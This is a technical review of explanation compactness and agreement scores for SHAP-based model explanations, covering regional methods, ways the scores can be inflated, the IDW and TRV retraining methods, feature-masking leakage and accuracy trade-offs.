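The first result holds because an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. Other applicants will almost never have exactly the same income, so a deep enough tree can have separate outputs for a very narrow range of incomes around this applicant's. Adjusting the outputs in such ranges can produce the required SHAP values without changing the predictions for anyone in the sample. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight different outputs, so it can't make these adjustments once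 it has to fit enough other applicants.

The second result is more surprising because SHAP works so well for additive models. Each attribution is exactly the feature's main effect for this applicant, minus that effect's average. But this gives the height of a curve at only one point, and if the curve can jump anywhere, the user can't infer its height at one income from its height at another. The user therefore needs to know that the main effects are simple, as well as that there are no interactions. Molnar and colleagues' third measure assesses that simplicity.

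Günther and colleagues show that the negative results hold for any finite number of applicants, so adding more explanations doesn't help. XCP and Sim both summarize a finite table of SHAP values, so they can't rule out more than the full table does. If all we know is that a model is some decision tree, a high Sim for a thousand applicants doesn't exclude any behaviour for the next thousand.

This standard is strict because it counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for finding bugs or exploring data. Their results for SHAP also don't cover small neural networks like the ones Lomuscio and colleagues trained. But the results suggest reporting a limit on the model's complexity, such as tree depth, along with any score based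 on its explanations.

### Explaining one region at a time

If explanations differ because the model treats groups differently, making them all alike would require changing the model. Regional methods such as R-LOCO leave the model and its interactions unchanged and look for groups within which the local effects agree.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) does this with an algorithm called GADGET. In one version, GADGET starts by drawing a curve for every row of data, showing how the output would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. The average of these curves is a common global explanation called the partial dependence plot. For a model of bike rentals, the average curve for the hour of the day hides that the hour affects rentals differently on working days and days off.

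To measure how much the individual curves vary around their average, GADGET shifts each curve to a mean of zero and adds up the squared distances from the average curve. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this sum, the heterogeneity, depends only on interactions. The main effect adds the same shape to every curve, so subtracting the average removes it.

GADGET then works like a decision tree. It tries every way of splitting the data on one feature, such as home ownership or income above some value, and calculates the heterogeneity that would remain in the two parts. It keeps the split that leaves the least and repeats the process within each part. If it can split on every feature that interacts with the features of interest, enough splits will bring the heterogeneity to zero, and the model will be additive in the features of interest within each region.

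Herbinger and colleagues tried this on simulated data in which the outcome rose with $x_1$ when $x_3$ was positive and fell with $x_1$ otherwise. The average curve for $x_1$ in a neural network trained on these data was almost flat, which wrongly suggests that $x_1$ has no effect. GADGET made a single split, at $x_3 \approx 0$, which removed nearly all the heterogeneity.

In the switching model, the output rises one for one with income for homeowners and stays flat for renters, so the average curve has a slope of 0.5, which matches neither group. Splitting the data on home ownership gives each group a curve that fits all its members. If we then calculate a renter's SHAP values using only renters as background data, income gets an attribution of zero.

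Heterogeneity has advantages over Sim as a measure of agreement because it accounts for both the direction and the size of effects and needs no relevance threshold. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) takes the square root of the average squared distance between the individual effects and the average effect, which gives the typical gap in the units of the model's output. For income in the switching model, this gap is 0.5. *Effector* (2024), a Python package for regional explanations, reports heterogeneity alongside each feature's importance and the share of the model's variance that the explanation reproduces.

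Regional methods can also reduce disagreement between explanation methods. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes this disagreement to differences in how the methods handle interactions and correlated features. It looks for regions where these differences have little influence, so that the methods give similar answers.

Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, fit a linear model in each region. They divide the input space into boxes and keep splitting until a linear model explains at least 95% of the variation in the black box's outputs within the box, or until the box contains too few points. The coefficients for a box are the local explanation for everyone in it. The global explanation is the average of the absolute coefficients over all boxes, weighted by their volume:

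$$I_j = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{R} V_R\,\bigl|\beta_j^{R}\bigr|$$

Here $V_R$ is the volume of box $R$, $V$ is the total volume, and $\beta_j^R$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ in that box.

With explanations of this kind, Sim would behave as Lomuscio and colleagues intended. A linear model needs only one box, so every local explanation matches the global one and Sim is 1. The switching model needs two boxes, one that uses income and one that uses savings. The global list includes both features but each local explanation includes only one, so Sim is 0.67. One drawback is that boxes are weighted by volume, so a large box with hardly any applicants can count for more than a small one that contains most of them.

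GLEAMS also assumes all features are continuous, so it does not officially support home ownership as a feature, and it works less well as the number of features grows. Visani and colleagues checked whether features with larger attributions had more effect on predictions within each box. For a neural network predicting wine quality, GLEAMS had a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.53 for SHAP. For a network predicting house prices from more features, it had a rank correlation of −0.19, compared with 0.82 for SHAP. They think querying the black box at more points would help.

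The groups also have to be based on the right information. Amoukou and Brunel clustered people by their SHAP values and gave each cluster its average explanation. On a diabetes dataset, these averages identified the important features no better than ordinary SHAP values did, while R-LOCO's groups did better. They conclude that SHAP values don't contain enough information to find the groups that a model treats differently.

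Regional explanations also give people more to read. For data like Jagged Boundary, where a different feature matters in each of two clusters, two short explanations are enough. Smooth interactions can need many more. If the effect of $x_1$ is proportional to $x_2$, and $x_2$ is evenly spread over its range, cutting that range into $k$ equal slices reduces the variance of the effect within each slice to $1/k^2$ of the original. Getting it down to 1% takes ten slices, each with its own explanation. Herbinger and colleagues therefore advise, in most cases, against splitting until no heterogeneity is left, and let the user decide how many regions are worth having.

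## Can the scores rise without the model becoming easier to understand?

Both scores can improve a lot while the model stays as hard to understand as before. Small calculations based only on the definitions show this. Lomuscio and colleagues did not make these calculations, but anyone can check them by hand. Most of the problems have a fairly simple remedy.

### Less confident predictions

Suppose the bank takes every probability $p$ that its model predicts and pulls it towards 0.5 by a factor of ten:

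$$p' = 0.5 + \frac{p - 0.5}{10}$$

If each output's distance from 0.5 shrinks tenfold, an applicant's output of 0.9 becomes 0.54 and another's output of 0.2 becomes 0.47. No decision changes, because every output stays on the same side of 0.5. The SHAP values also shrink tenfold, because each is an average of differences between outputs. Attributions of 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.030, 0.008 and 0.002. Two of the three now fall below the usual threshold of 0.01, so XCP rises from 0% to 67%.

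Dividing the attributions by ten has the same effect on the scores as raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1, so it can never lower XCP, but it can raise or lower Sim.

A bank would have no reason to shrink its probabilities this much, but milder shrinking is routine. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a common correction makes their probabilities less extreme without changing any classification. The correction improves the model, but a loan officer still has just as many features to think about. The accuracy and fairness measures that Lomuscio and colleagues report would not reveal the change, because they depend only on the classifications.

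Normalizing the attributions before applying a threshold prevents this. As shares of their total, the three attributions are 75%, 20% and 5% both before and after the shrinking, so any threshold on the shares gives the same XCP. Like entropy, though, shares don't reflect how large the total was. Dividing instead by the model's average total over all applicants removes the model's scale but keeps the differences between people.

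The fixed threshold also does badly in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, where a count of the entries below a threshold passes only one of six tests. Among those it fails is the test that the score should stay the same when every entry is multiplied by the same number. The test it passes requires a list to become sparser when zeros are added, so irrelevant columns inflate the count just as they inflate the Gini index.

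### A model that always gives the same answer

If we pull the probabilities all the way to 0.5, every applicant gets the same output and every attribution is zero, so XCP is 100%. Neither the global explanation nor any local one has relevant features, so Sim is 1. The model scores perfectly on both measures even though it is useless. Subhash and colleagues describe a similar danger for explanation methods, where minimizing only how much explanations change with the input leads to a constant, trivial explanation.

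If the two outcomes are about equally common, as they were after Lomuscio and colleagues rebalanced their data, a model that always predicts the same outcome is only about 50% accurate. Accuracy is less useful for detecting such a model when one outcome is rare. If 1% of card payments are fraudulent, a model that never predicts fraud is 99% accurate.

Even a useful fraud model can get an almost perfect score merely because its attributions for most payments are too small to reach the threshold. Suppose it gives 99% of payments a fraud probability of 0.5% and the rest a probability of 90%. The average output is about 1.4%, so the attributions for an ordinary payment add up to only −0.009. If they all have the same sign, none of them can reach the threshold, and XCP is 100% for 99% of payments. If the attributions for every flagged payment also share a sign, and no feature ever has more than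 half of a payment's total, the global list is empty too and Sim is 1 for all the ordinary payments. But customers will ask about the 1% of payments that the model flags. Calculating the scores separately for those payments would show how long their explanations are.

Normalizing also helps when the model is constant. The shares are then zero divided by zero, so the score is undefined instead of perfect, which makes the problem easier to notice.

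### Agreement on what to leave out

Sim counts a feature as agreement when both explanations leave it out, so it can be high even when they have no relevant feature in common. The cancer dataset that Lomuscio and colleagues used has 30 features. If a local and a global explanation for it each have three relevant features and share none, they both leave out the other 24, so their Sim is 24/30, or 0.8. Their Jaccard similarity, which ignores features that both leave out, is 0.

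More generally, if $a$ features are relevant locally and $b$ globally, out of $m$, then

$$\mathrm{Sim} \ge \left|\,1 - \frac{a+b}{m}\,\right|$$

When the lists are short enough not to overlap, in the worst case they share no features and differ on $a+b$ of them. When $a+b$ is greater than $m$, the lists must overlap, so the bound rises again.

For short lists, the lowest possible Sim is XCP minus $b/m$. If the global list has three of the 30 features, raising an applicant's XCP from 60% to 90% raises the lowest possible Sim from 0.5 to 0.8. Greater compactness alone can therefore raise Sim, so the two scores are not independent evidence that a model has improved.

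Sim can rise even while agreement disappears. The definitions show that this can happen when retraining shortens both the local and the global explanation.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant features on each list | 12 | 3 |
| Features on both lists | 8 | 0 |
| XCP | 60% | 90% |
| Sim | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.50 | 0 |
| Kuncheva's index | 0.44 | −0.11 |

The Jaccard similarity has the opposite bias. Two lists of 12 features chosen at random from 30 have an average similarity of about a quarter, while two random lists of three average only 0.06, so a model with compact explanations starts at a disadvantage. Kuncheva's index, in the last row, removes this effect. For two lists of $k$ features with $o$ in common, it is

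$$\frac{om - k^2}{k(m-k)}$$

Random lists score 0 on average, whatever their length, and identical lists score 1. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) calls this property correction for chance.

These measures come from research on feature selection, where a biologist might want to know whether an algorithm picks the same genes each time it is run on a new sample of patients. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) lists one measure with the same formula as Sim, along with the Jaccard similarity and Kuncheva's index. According to *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024), the last two appear to be the most widely accepted.

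Kuncheva's index requires lists of equal length, which a threshold doesn't guarantee. But we can correct Sim directly. If the lists were random, Sim would average

$$E = 1 - \frac{a+b}{m} + \frac{2ab}{m^2}$$

and $(\mathrm{Sim} - E)/(1 - E)$ measures the agreement beyond that. When $a$ and $b$ are equal, this works out to be exactly Kuncheva's index.

### How many columns is one feature?

Both scores can rise when a feature is encoded differently, even though the reader's task stays the same. Suppose a bank's model has six features, one of which is the applicant's region, and a prediction depends on three of the others. XCP is 50%. If the bank codes each of ten regions as a separate yes-or-no column, the model has 15 columns, still with three relevant ones, and XCP rises to 80%. If the local and global lists differ on two features, the same change raises Sim from 0.67 to 0.87.

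A relevant category can also disappear from the explanation. If region has an attribution of 0.05 and SHAP spreads it evenly over the ten columns, each column gets 0.005, which is below the threshold.

Adding up the attributions of a category's columns before counting helps, but the sum doesn't generally equal the value that SHAP would assign to the category as a single feature. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, point out that the extra columns change the number of features among which SHAP divides the credit. Suppose that the model's output for an applicant rises only when income and two region columns are all included. SHAP gives each of the three columns a third of the credit, so region gets two thirds in total. If region were a single feature, region and income would each get half, so splitting region into columns also reduces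 the credit given to income.

Amoukou and colleagues tried this on a simulated model with three numerical features and a category with three values. The attributions changed dramatically depending on how the category was coded, and they often had the wrong sign. Amoukou and colleagues recommend treating all the columns of a category as one player. Their analysis covers the version of SHAP that draws missing values from similar rows, whereas Lomuscio and colleagues used the version that ignores the known values. For that version, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the columns' attributions a "common misconception". It recommends the Owen value, which divides the credit among the original features first, then splits each feature's share among its columns.

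A similar question arises with numerical features, because analysts often group ages or incomes into bands. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained models on US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with age either exact or in bands. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features by importance. Where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. They trained a new model each time in this experiment, so part of the change may reflect a real difference in how much the models used age. Anyone comparing two models should at least code the features the same way for both.

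### Features that carry the same information

Near-copies of a feature can have the same effect as splitting a category. If monthly income has an attribution of 0.016, it is above the threshold and counts as relevant. If the data also include annual income and the model spreads its weight equally over the two, each gets 0.008, and income disappears from the explanation. If the original attribution were 0.03, each would get 0.015, so both would stay above the threshold and the explanation would be one feature longer. In both cases, the model still uses the same information.

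Agreement also falls when the local explanation lists monthly income and the global one lists annual income, because Sim and the Jaccard similarity both count two disagreements. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability* proposes measures that give credit for similar features as well as identical ones. Treating strongly correlated columns as one feature would address the problem in both scores.

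Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, studied such effects with 24 artificial datasets of two features each. The outcome depended on both features in half of the datasets and only on the first feature in the rest. They varied the correlation between the features from none to perfect and randomly reversed either none, a quarter or half of the outcomes.

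When only the first feature mattered and no outcomes were reversed, a random forest predicted perfectly at every level of correlation. But the second feature's share of the forest's importance rose from 16% when the features were uncorrelated to 51% when they were identical. A single decision tree also predicted perfectly, and it used only the first feature at every level. Two equally accurate models of the same data can therefore differ in compactness because one spreads importance across redundant features.

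Ayad and colleagues also compared six explanation methods, including LIME and three versions of SHAP. Noise in the outcomes lowered the importance of both features for all six. With a fixed importance threshold, fewer features might then count as important, so a model of noisier data could look easier to understand. LIME and a similar method, local surrogates, gave too much importance to the irrelevant feature.

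The choice of method also affected compactness on real data. For a random forest that predicted heart disease, local surrogates needed six features to reach 90% accuracy, while the other five methods each needed one. These counts call for some caution, because Ayad and colleagues also report that Kernel SHAP reached only 18% accuracy with five features, which is hard to reconcile with 90% with one. Still, XCPs from different methods are not comparable.

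### Choosing the background

SHAP has little to explain when the background rows resemble the applicant. If the only background row is the applicant's own, every attribution is zero and XCP is 100%.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how the choice of background changes an explanation, using a model that adds up its four inputs, here 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a background of zeros, the attributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a hundred random rows with values between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Both explanations are correct, but they compare the inputs with different backgrounds, so the first input goes from least to most important even though the model and its inputs are the same.

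Explanations can differ even when their background samples are drawn at random from the same dataset. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explained each prediction five times, using 100 background rows each time. In one example, a neural network refused someone credit with high confidence, and two runs had none of their top three reasons in common. On a larger credit dataset, the most important feature differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs for the same type of network. Most changes in the attributions were small, but they were enough to reorder features with similar attributions.

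*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that SHAP values fluctuate less with a larger background dataset, and that SHAP ranks the most and least important features more reliably than those in between. A threshold is also likely to fall among these middle features.

Lomuscio and colleagues chose their four background rows by K-means, a method that groups similar rows. K-means makes repeated runs more consistent, but consistent explanations can still be inaccurate. On the larger credit dataset, Hwang, Lee and colleagues compared explanations based on K-means with ones that used all the training rows. The average distance was 0.026 to 0.051, depending on the model, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 for random samples. Spread evenly over the ten features, the K-means distances amount to about 0.008 to 0.016 per feature, close to the 0.01 threshold.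 These K-means summaries had up to 100 rows, and four rows may well represent the data less accurately.

Recomputing the scores with several large random backgrounds and reporting the range would show how much of a difference between models comes from the background. The right group of people to compare against would still depend on what the bank wants to know.

### Short explanations that leave too much out

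An explanation can also be short because it omits a large part of the reason. Suppose income has an attribution of 0.20 and 40 other features have 0.009 each. Only income is above the threshold, so XCP is 98%. But the other features' attributions add up to 0.36, which is 64% of the total. A loan officer who reads that income explains the decision is missing most of the reason for it. Reporting XCP together with the share of the total attribution that falls below the threshold would reveal this.

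Subhash and colleagues describe the conflict between faithfulness and simplicity behind this example. If a model is too complex to serve as its own explanation, making the explanation more faithful brings it closer to a full copy of the model, which nobody can follow. They mention image methods whose heatmaps look clean but don't reflect the model well. They also cite a proposal to judge explanation methods across the whole range from the most faithful explanation to the simplest, rather than at one point.

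*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that every explanation method has to balance faithfulness against complexity and how much explanations vary between inputs, and that the right balance depends on the task. It optimizes explanations for these properties directly, instead of leaving the balance to the design of a method such as SHAP.

Faithfulness is also difficult to measure. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares explanations that use a limited number of features, five in one experiment. One test averages an explanation's errors over many inputs similar to the applicant. Another uses only inputs that match the applicant on the listed features, which is the situation the reader has in mind. An explanation can be accurate on average but wrong for people who share the features it lists. The two tests ranked the methods differently.

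### Making a model look harmless

In the cases so far, the scores were misleading by accident, but someone might also want them to be misleading. For example, a bank that relies on age or race has a reason to show explanations in which those features hardly appear.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues found that the scores can rise without any change to the model. They changed only the form in which a protected feature reached the explanation method. For one person in a census dataset, age fell from first to fifth in importance, and its attribution fell from 0.99 to 0.37. In a second dataset, about public health insurance, the importance of race fell close to zero. Most of the explanations still passed a common check of whether the attributions add up to the model's original decision. At least 88% passed when the protected feature was age, and at least 98% when it was race.

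Other researchers have achieved similar results with different methods, such as choosing background rows in a biased way. Subhash and colleagues conclude that attacks like these can make explanations useless for checking whether a model is fair.

Neither XCP nor Sim would show that a protected feature had been hidden from the explanations. XCP goes up if the feature drops below the threshold and nothing takes its place. Sim has no disagreement about the feature to measure if it is missing from every local explanation and the global one. Hwang, Bell and colleagues do not offer a technical defence, but they recommend that audits cover how a company prepares its data as well as the model. An auditor with access to the model can also test it directly by changing an applicant's age and checking whether the prediction changes.

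### Comparing versions of one model

The best defence of the scores is that Lomuscio and colleagues meant them for comparing a retrained model with the original, not for ranking unrelated models. They also kept the columns, the threshold and the explanation method fixed.

This removes several of the distortions. Splitting categories can't favour either version, and neither can the choice between SHAP and LIME or a difference in units. The researchers also report accuracy on balanced data, which would reveal a model that had come to give the same answer every time.

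Output scale remains a problem because XCP rises whether retraining makes a model more selective or just less confident. Correlated features can still matter if the retrained model relies on one of two nearly identical features where the old one used both. Shared absences cause the most trouble in this comparison because the retraining is meant to shorten explanations, which raises the lowest possible Sim. A higher minimum doesn't guarantee a higher Sim, though. With one of the two retraining methods, explanations became more compact on all four datasets, but Sim improved consistently on only two.

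The background also changed in that method, because Lomuscio and colleagues altered the data at each round and chose four new background rows from the altered version. The retrained model takes altered rows as input, so it can't simply use the original background. A fairer test would normalize the attributions, use several backgrounds for each version, and check whether the retrained model still scores better.

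## How much accuracy does a better score cost?

A model that has to rely on fewer features, or on the same features for everybody, may make more mistakes. Lomuscio and colleagues checked for this loss of accuracy by retraining neural networks on four datasets and comparing accuracy, XCP and Sim before and after. Three of the datasets are medical (Cancer, HeartRisk and Kidney), and the fourth, Student, covers secondary school performance. Each dataset has two possible outcomes. The networks have one hidden layer with as many neurons as the dataset has columns.

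The two retraining methods use the SHAP attributions of an ordinary network to suppress, in each row of data, the features that mattered little to that row's prediction. A new network trained on the altered data is a streamlined model. Both methods mostly use zero as the neutral value. After rescaling, zero is the average of a numerical column and the midpoint between the codes for yes (1) and no (−1).

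### Weighting the data by importance

The first method, Iterative Dataset Weighting (IDW), has five steps:

1. Train a network on the original data.
2. Calculate the SHAP attributions for every row.
3. Multiply each value in the dataset by the absolute size of its attribution.
4. Divide each column by its standard deviation, so that all columns vary equally again.
5. Train a new network on the result.

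The third step is $D_1 = |E_0| \odot D_0$, where $D_0$ is the original dataset, $E_0$ is the table of attributions, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Lomuscio and colleagues ran the whole procedure up to four times, starting each repeat from the data altered in the previous run.

The intention is that unimportant values shrink towards zero. For a linear model with independent features, we can work out what actually happens. An attribution is then the feature's coefficient times its value, so the third step replaces a value $x$ with a multiple of $x|x|$, which is its square with the original sign. The fourth step cancels the coefficient. A column that hardly matters to the first model therefore ends up on the same scale as the most important one, and only the pattern within each column changes. If the column has a normal distribution, the values change like this:

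| Original value | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 7.90 |

Values near the average shrink almost to zero, and extreme values grow. Explanations get shorter because a value close to zero usually gets a small attribution. Accuracy can fall because someone slightly above average now has almost the same value as someone slightly below. The networks in the experiments were not linear, so this only roughly describes how IDW affected them.

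### Keeping only the top features

The second method, Targeted Replacement Values (TRV), needs only one round. The user chooses $K$, the maximum number of features anyone should have to consider. For each row, TRV keeps the $K$ features with the largest attributions and replaces the others with a fixed value.

The replacement is zero for yes-or-no columns, including those made from categories. For a numerical column, it is the median of the feature's values in rows where its attribution was below 0.01. For example, if income hardly affects predictions for people with average incomes, the replacement will be close to the average income.

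Lomuscio and colleagues tried $K$ = 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The plots in the conference version show only $K$ = 3, 5 and 10 for HeartRisk, which has just 15 columns.

### What happened to the scores

The paper plots the accuracies and scores without printing their values, so the results are mostly available as descriptions.

| Dataset | Columns | Accuracy with IDW | Sim with IDW | Accuracy with TRV |
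|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 30 | Negligible loss | Generally rose | Largely kept |
| Kidney | 37 | Negligible loss | No general rise | Largely kept |
| HeartRisk | 15 | Larger loss | Rose only in round four | Largely kept |
| Student | 43 | Larger loss | Generally rose | Some loss |

XCP rose on all four datasets with both methods. After four rounds of IDW, the HeartRisk network gave importance to only about four of its 15 features, which corresponds to an XCP of about 73%. With TRV, Sim also tended to rise as $K$ got smaller. Lomuscio and colleagues consider TRV the better trade-off because XCP improved without an equally large drop in accuracy. They also compared the error rates for men and women on HeartRisk and Student, and neither method changed these much.

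The comparison models were ordinary networks trained with a penalty on large weights, a standard way to make a model simpler. Their explanations were consistently less compact than those of the streamlined models. But the comparison used only one penalty strength, 0.0001, and a stronger penalty might have made the explanations more compact.

The reported accuracies may be somewhat too high. To balance the outcomes, Lomuscio and colleagues used SMOTE, which creates artificial rows for the rarer outcome by interpolating between existing ones. They treat test accuracy as unaffected by imbalance, which suggests that the test data include artificial rows. If they separated the test data only after applying SMOTE, some test rows would be interpolated from training rows and therefore easy to classify. This would affect both the original and streamlined networks, so it matters more for the level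 of accuracy than for the differences between them.

### Would deleting columns work as well?

A much simpler way to shorten explanations is to delete columns for everyone. Lomuscio and colleagues tried this with SelectKBest, a tool that scores each column separately by how well it distinguishes the outcomes and keeps the best $K$. The resulting models were about as accurate as the streamlined ones for both IDW and TRV.

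Deleting columns also guarantees a minimum for both scores, because a deleted column has no local or global attribution. If the scores are computed over all $m$ original columns and $K$ of them remain, neither XCP nor Sim can be lower than $1 - K/m$. For HeartRisk with three columns left, XCP is at least 80% and Sim is at least 0.8.

TRV has no such guarantee, because the replaced values can still receive attributions in the retrained network. With $K = 3$, its global explanation for HeartRisk had six features. If each patient had three relevant features, all among those six, XCP would be 80% and Sim would be 0.8, only matching the minimum scores for deleting columns. Lomuscio and colleagues do not report either score for the models with deleted columns.

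They still conclude that their methods do better than global selection, because a streamlined model can use different features for different people. That is an advantage if blood pressure determines one patient's risk and smoking determines another's. But it is an odd argument to combine with Sim, which gives a model a higher score for using the same features for everyone. They also say a full comparison needs a more thorough analysis.

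### The old model is still part of the new one

To classify a new patient with a streamlined model, a hospital would have to run the original network many times to calculate SHAP attributions, alter the patient's data, and then run the new network. Lomuscio and colleagues state that IDW alters the test rows as well as the training rows. They imply the same for TRV by saying that the models receive replaced values "for every input sample".

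The reported accuracy is still a fair measure of the whole procedure, because altering a test row does not require knowing its true outcome. But XCP and Sim describe only the last step. The whole procedure contains the old black box, the explanation method and a second black box, so it is more complicated than before.

The altered data can also contain part of the old model's output. In the earlier example, a bank judges homeowners by their income and renters by their savings. A homeowner and a renter both have an income one standard deviation above average and savings one standard deviation below, so the model outputs 1 for the homeowner and −1 for the renter. The table shows their attributions, and their data after TRV with $K = 1$ and replacement values of zero.

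| | Home ownership | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner's attributions | +0.50 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Renter's attributions | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Homeowner's altered data | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Renter's altered data | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A new model can now get both outputs right by adding the altered income and savings. Its explanation for each person contains one feature, so XCP rises from 0% to 67%. Home ownership no longer appears in either explanation, even though it is the only difference between these two people. The new model doesn't need it because the old model already used it to determine which number to leave in the data.

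This does not work for everyone. For a homeowner with an average income and very high savings, TRV would drop the income figure and keep something else. If income and savings are independent and normally distributed, TRV keeps the right number for exactly three quarters of applicants.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines L2X, a method that trains two networks together. One selects the important features of each input, and the other makes a prediction from those features alone. When L2X could select only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, it still identified 96% of the digits. One pixel contains very little information about a digit, but its position can serve as a code. The first network can recognize a 3 and select a pixel in a place that it reserves for 3s, and the second network only has to learn the code.

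Jethani and colleagues also prove two general results about networks trained together in this way, with a penalty for selecting more features. If the features fully determine the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best strategy selects at most one feature per input. The best strategy also leaves out any feature that only determines which other features matter, as home ownership does for the bank.

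These proofs do not apply directly to IDW and TRV, because SHAP is not trained to encode information for the second network. A code as extreme as the one for digits is therefore unlikely. But the second network still learns from the altered data, including any pattern in what is missing. Jethani and colleagues raise the same objection to ROAR, an established test of explanations that masks features and retrains the model.

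Fixed replacement values make the pattern easier to see. In TRV, a zero in a yes-or-no column can only mean that the feature was unimportant to the original network, since the real values are 1 and −1. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profits depend on hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. If a method always replaces the temperature with zero on warm days, the zero itself reveals that the day was warm, and the method wrongly counts temperature as unimportant. The paper instead replaces a feature with random draws from its actual values, so that the predicting network has trouble telling which values are real. Its experiments found no leakage with this approach. Leakage is still possible, because separate draws for each feature can produce unusual combinations that a network might learn to recognize.

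High accuracy after masking therefore doesn't prove that the features shown to a user are enough to preserve the model's decision, because the pattern of hidden features may also carry information about that decision. EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, could show whether the features are enough. It trains a separate network on rows in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, so the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the answer. The researcher then gives this network the rows masked by the method being tested. In the bank example, the network would predict 0.5 if shown only an income of 1, because half of the applicants are renters, for whom income doesn't matter. The gap between 0.5 and the correct output of 1 would show that a feature is missing. Lomuscio and colleagues report no such test. Deleting the same columns for everyone avoids the problem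 because the pattern of missing data then carries no information about any one person's answer.

### Compactness and agreement can part ways

Besides retraining a model, a bank could get a better score by training several types of model and choosing among them. Munoz and colleagues compared four types, including XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They used two datasets: Adult, which contains census data for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, and US-Crime, which contains data for predicting crime rates in American communities. Here are their results for accuracy, alpha-feature importance (the share of features that hold 80% of the importance) and rank alignment (how far the top features for subgroups match those for the whole dataset).

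| Adult | Accuracy (higher is better) | Alpha-feature importance (lower is better) | Rank alignment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.874 | 0.083 | 0.321 |
| Logistic regression | 0.850 | 0.125 | 0.484 |
| Random forest | 0.849 | 0.125 | 0.421 |
| Neural network | 0.844 | 0.208 | 0.467 |

| US-Crime | Error (lower is better) | Alpha-feature importance (lower is better) | Rank alignment (higher is better) |
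|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.138 | 0.129 | 0.279 |
| Linear model | 0.138 | 0.158 | 0.706 |
| Random forest | 0.141 | 0.089 | 0.196 |
| Neural network | 0.181 | 0.485 | 0.426 |

On Adult, the most accurate model was also the most compact. Logistic regression had the highest rank alignment but was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost. On US-Crime, the linear model had by far the highest alignment and tied for the lowest root mean squared error, a measure that weights large mistakes heavily. In percentage terms, its error was higher than XGBoost's (0.286 against 0.234).

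On both datasets, the most compact model had the lowest alignment. This might partly be an artefact, because a compact model's list of top features can include minor ones in a nearly arbitrary order. The low alignment might also be real, if tree-based models rely on different features for different groups. Four models on each of two datasets are too few to tell which, but they show that improving one property does not automatically improve the other.

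### Looking for the best compromises

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. When there are several goals, it helps to discard the dominated models, since nobody should choose them. The remaining models make up the Pareto front.

If we consider only accuracy and compactness on Adult, XGBoost dominates the other three models and is the only one on the Pareto front. If we add rank alignment, logistic regression joins it. The random forest is not on the front because logistic regression is slightly more accurate, equally compact and better aligned. The neural network is worse than logistic regression on all three measures. The choice between XGBoost and logistic regression depends on how much accuracy we would give up for a given gain in alignment, which the scores don't determine.

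Instead of comparing a few finished models, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, search for a whole front at once. Their goals are high predictive performance and low values of three shares:

- the share of features that the model uses
- the share of feature pairs that interact
- the share of features whose effect is not guaranteed to go in one direction, as it does when a higher income can only help an applicant.

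Their search algorithm, EAGGA, imitates evolution. It starts with 100 candidate settings for XGBoost. Each candidate leaves out some features and sorts the rest into groups. Features can interact only within their group, and a group may also require all its features to have one-directional effects. EAGGA repeatedly combines and randomly alters candidates, trains the resulting models, and keeps the ones closest to the front while trying to keep them varied.

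Schneider and colleagues tested EAGGA on 20 datasets with between 4 and 970 features. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. One example predicts days with high ozone levels from 72 features. These are some of the models it found, alongside two ordinary ones:

| Model | AUC | Features used | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
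| EAGGA | 0.802 | 1 | 0% |
| EAGGA | 0.878 | 5 | 0% |
| EAGGA | 0.895 | 32 | 0% |
| EAGGA | 0.906 | 31 | 15% |
| Sparse linear model | 0.894 | 57 | 0% |
| Ordinary XGBoost | 0.915 | 72 | 100% |

Going from one feature to five raises the AUC by 0.076, while adding the other 67 features and every possible interaction raises it by only another 0.037. A five-feature model has an XCP of at least 93% for every prediction. On a dataset with 308 features, EAGGA's best models averaged an AUC of 0.860 with 29% of the features, compared with 0.864 for XGBoost models that used all of them.

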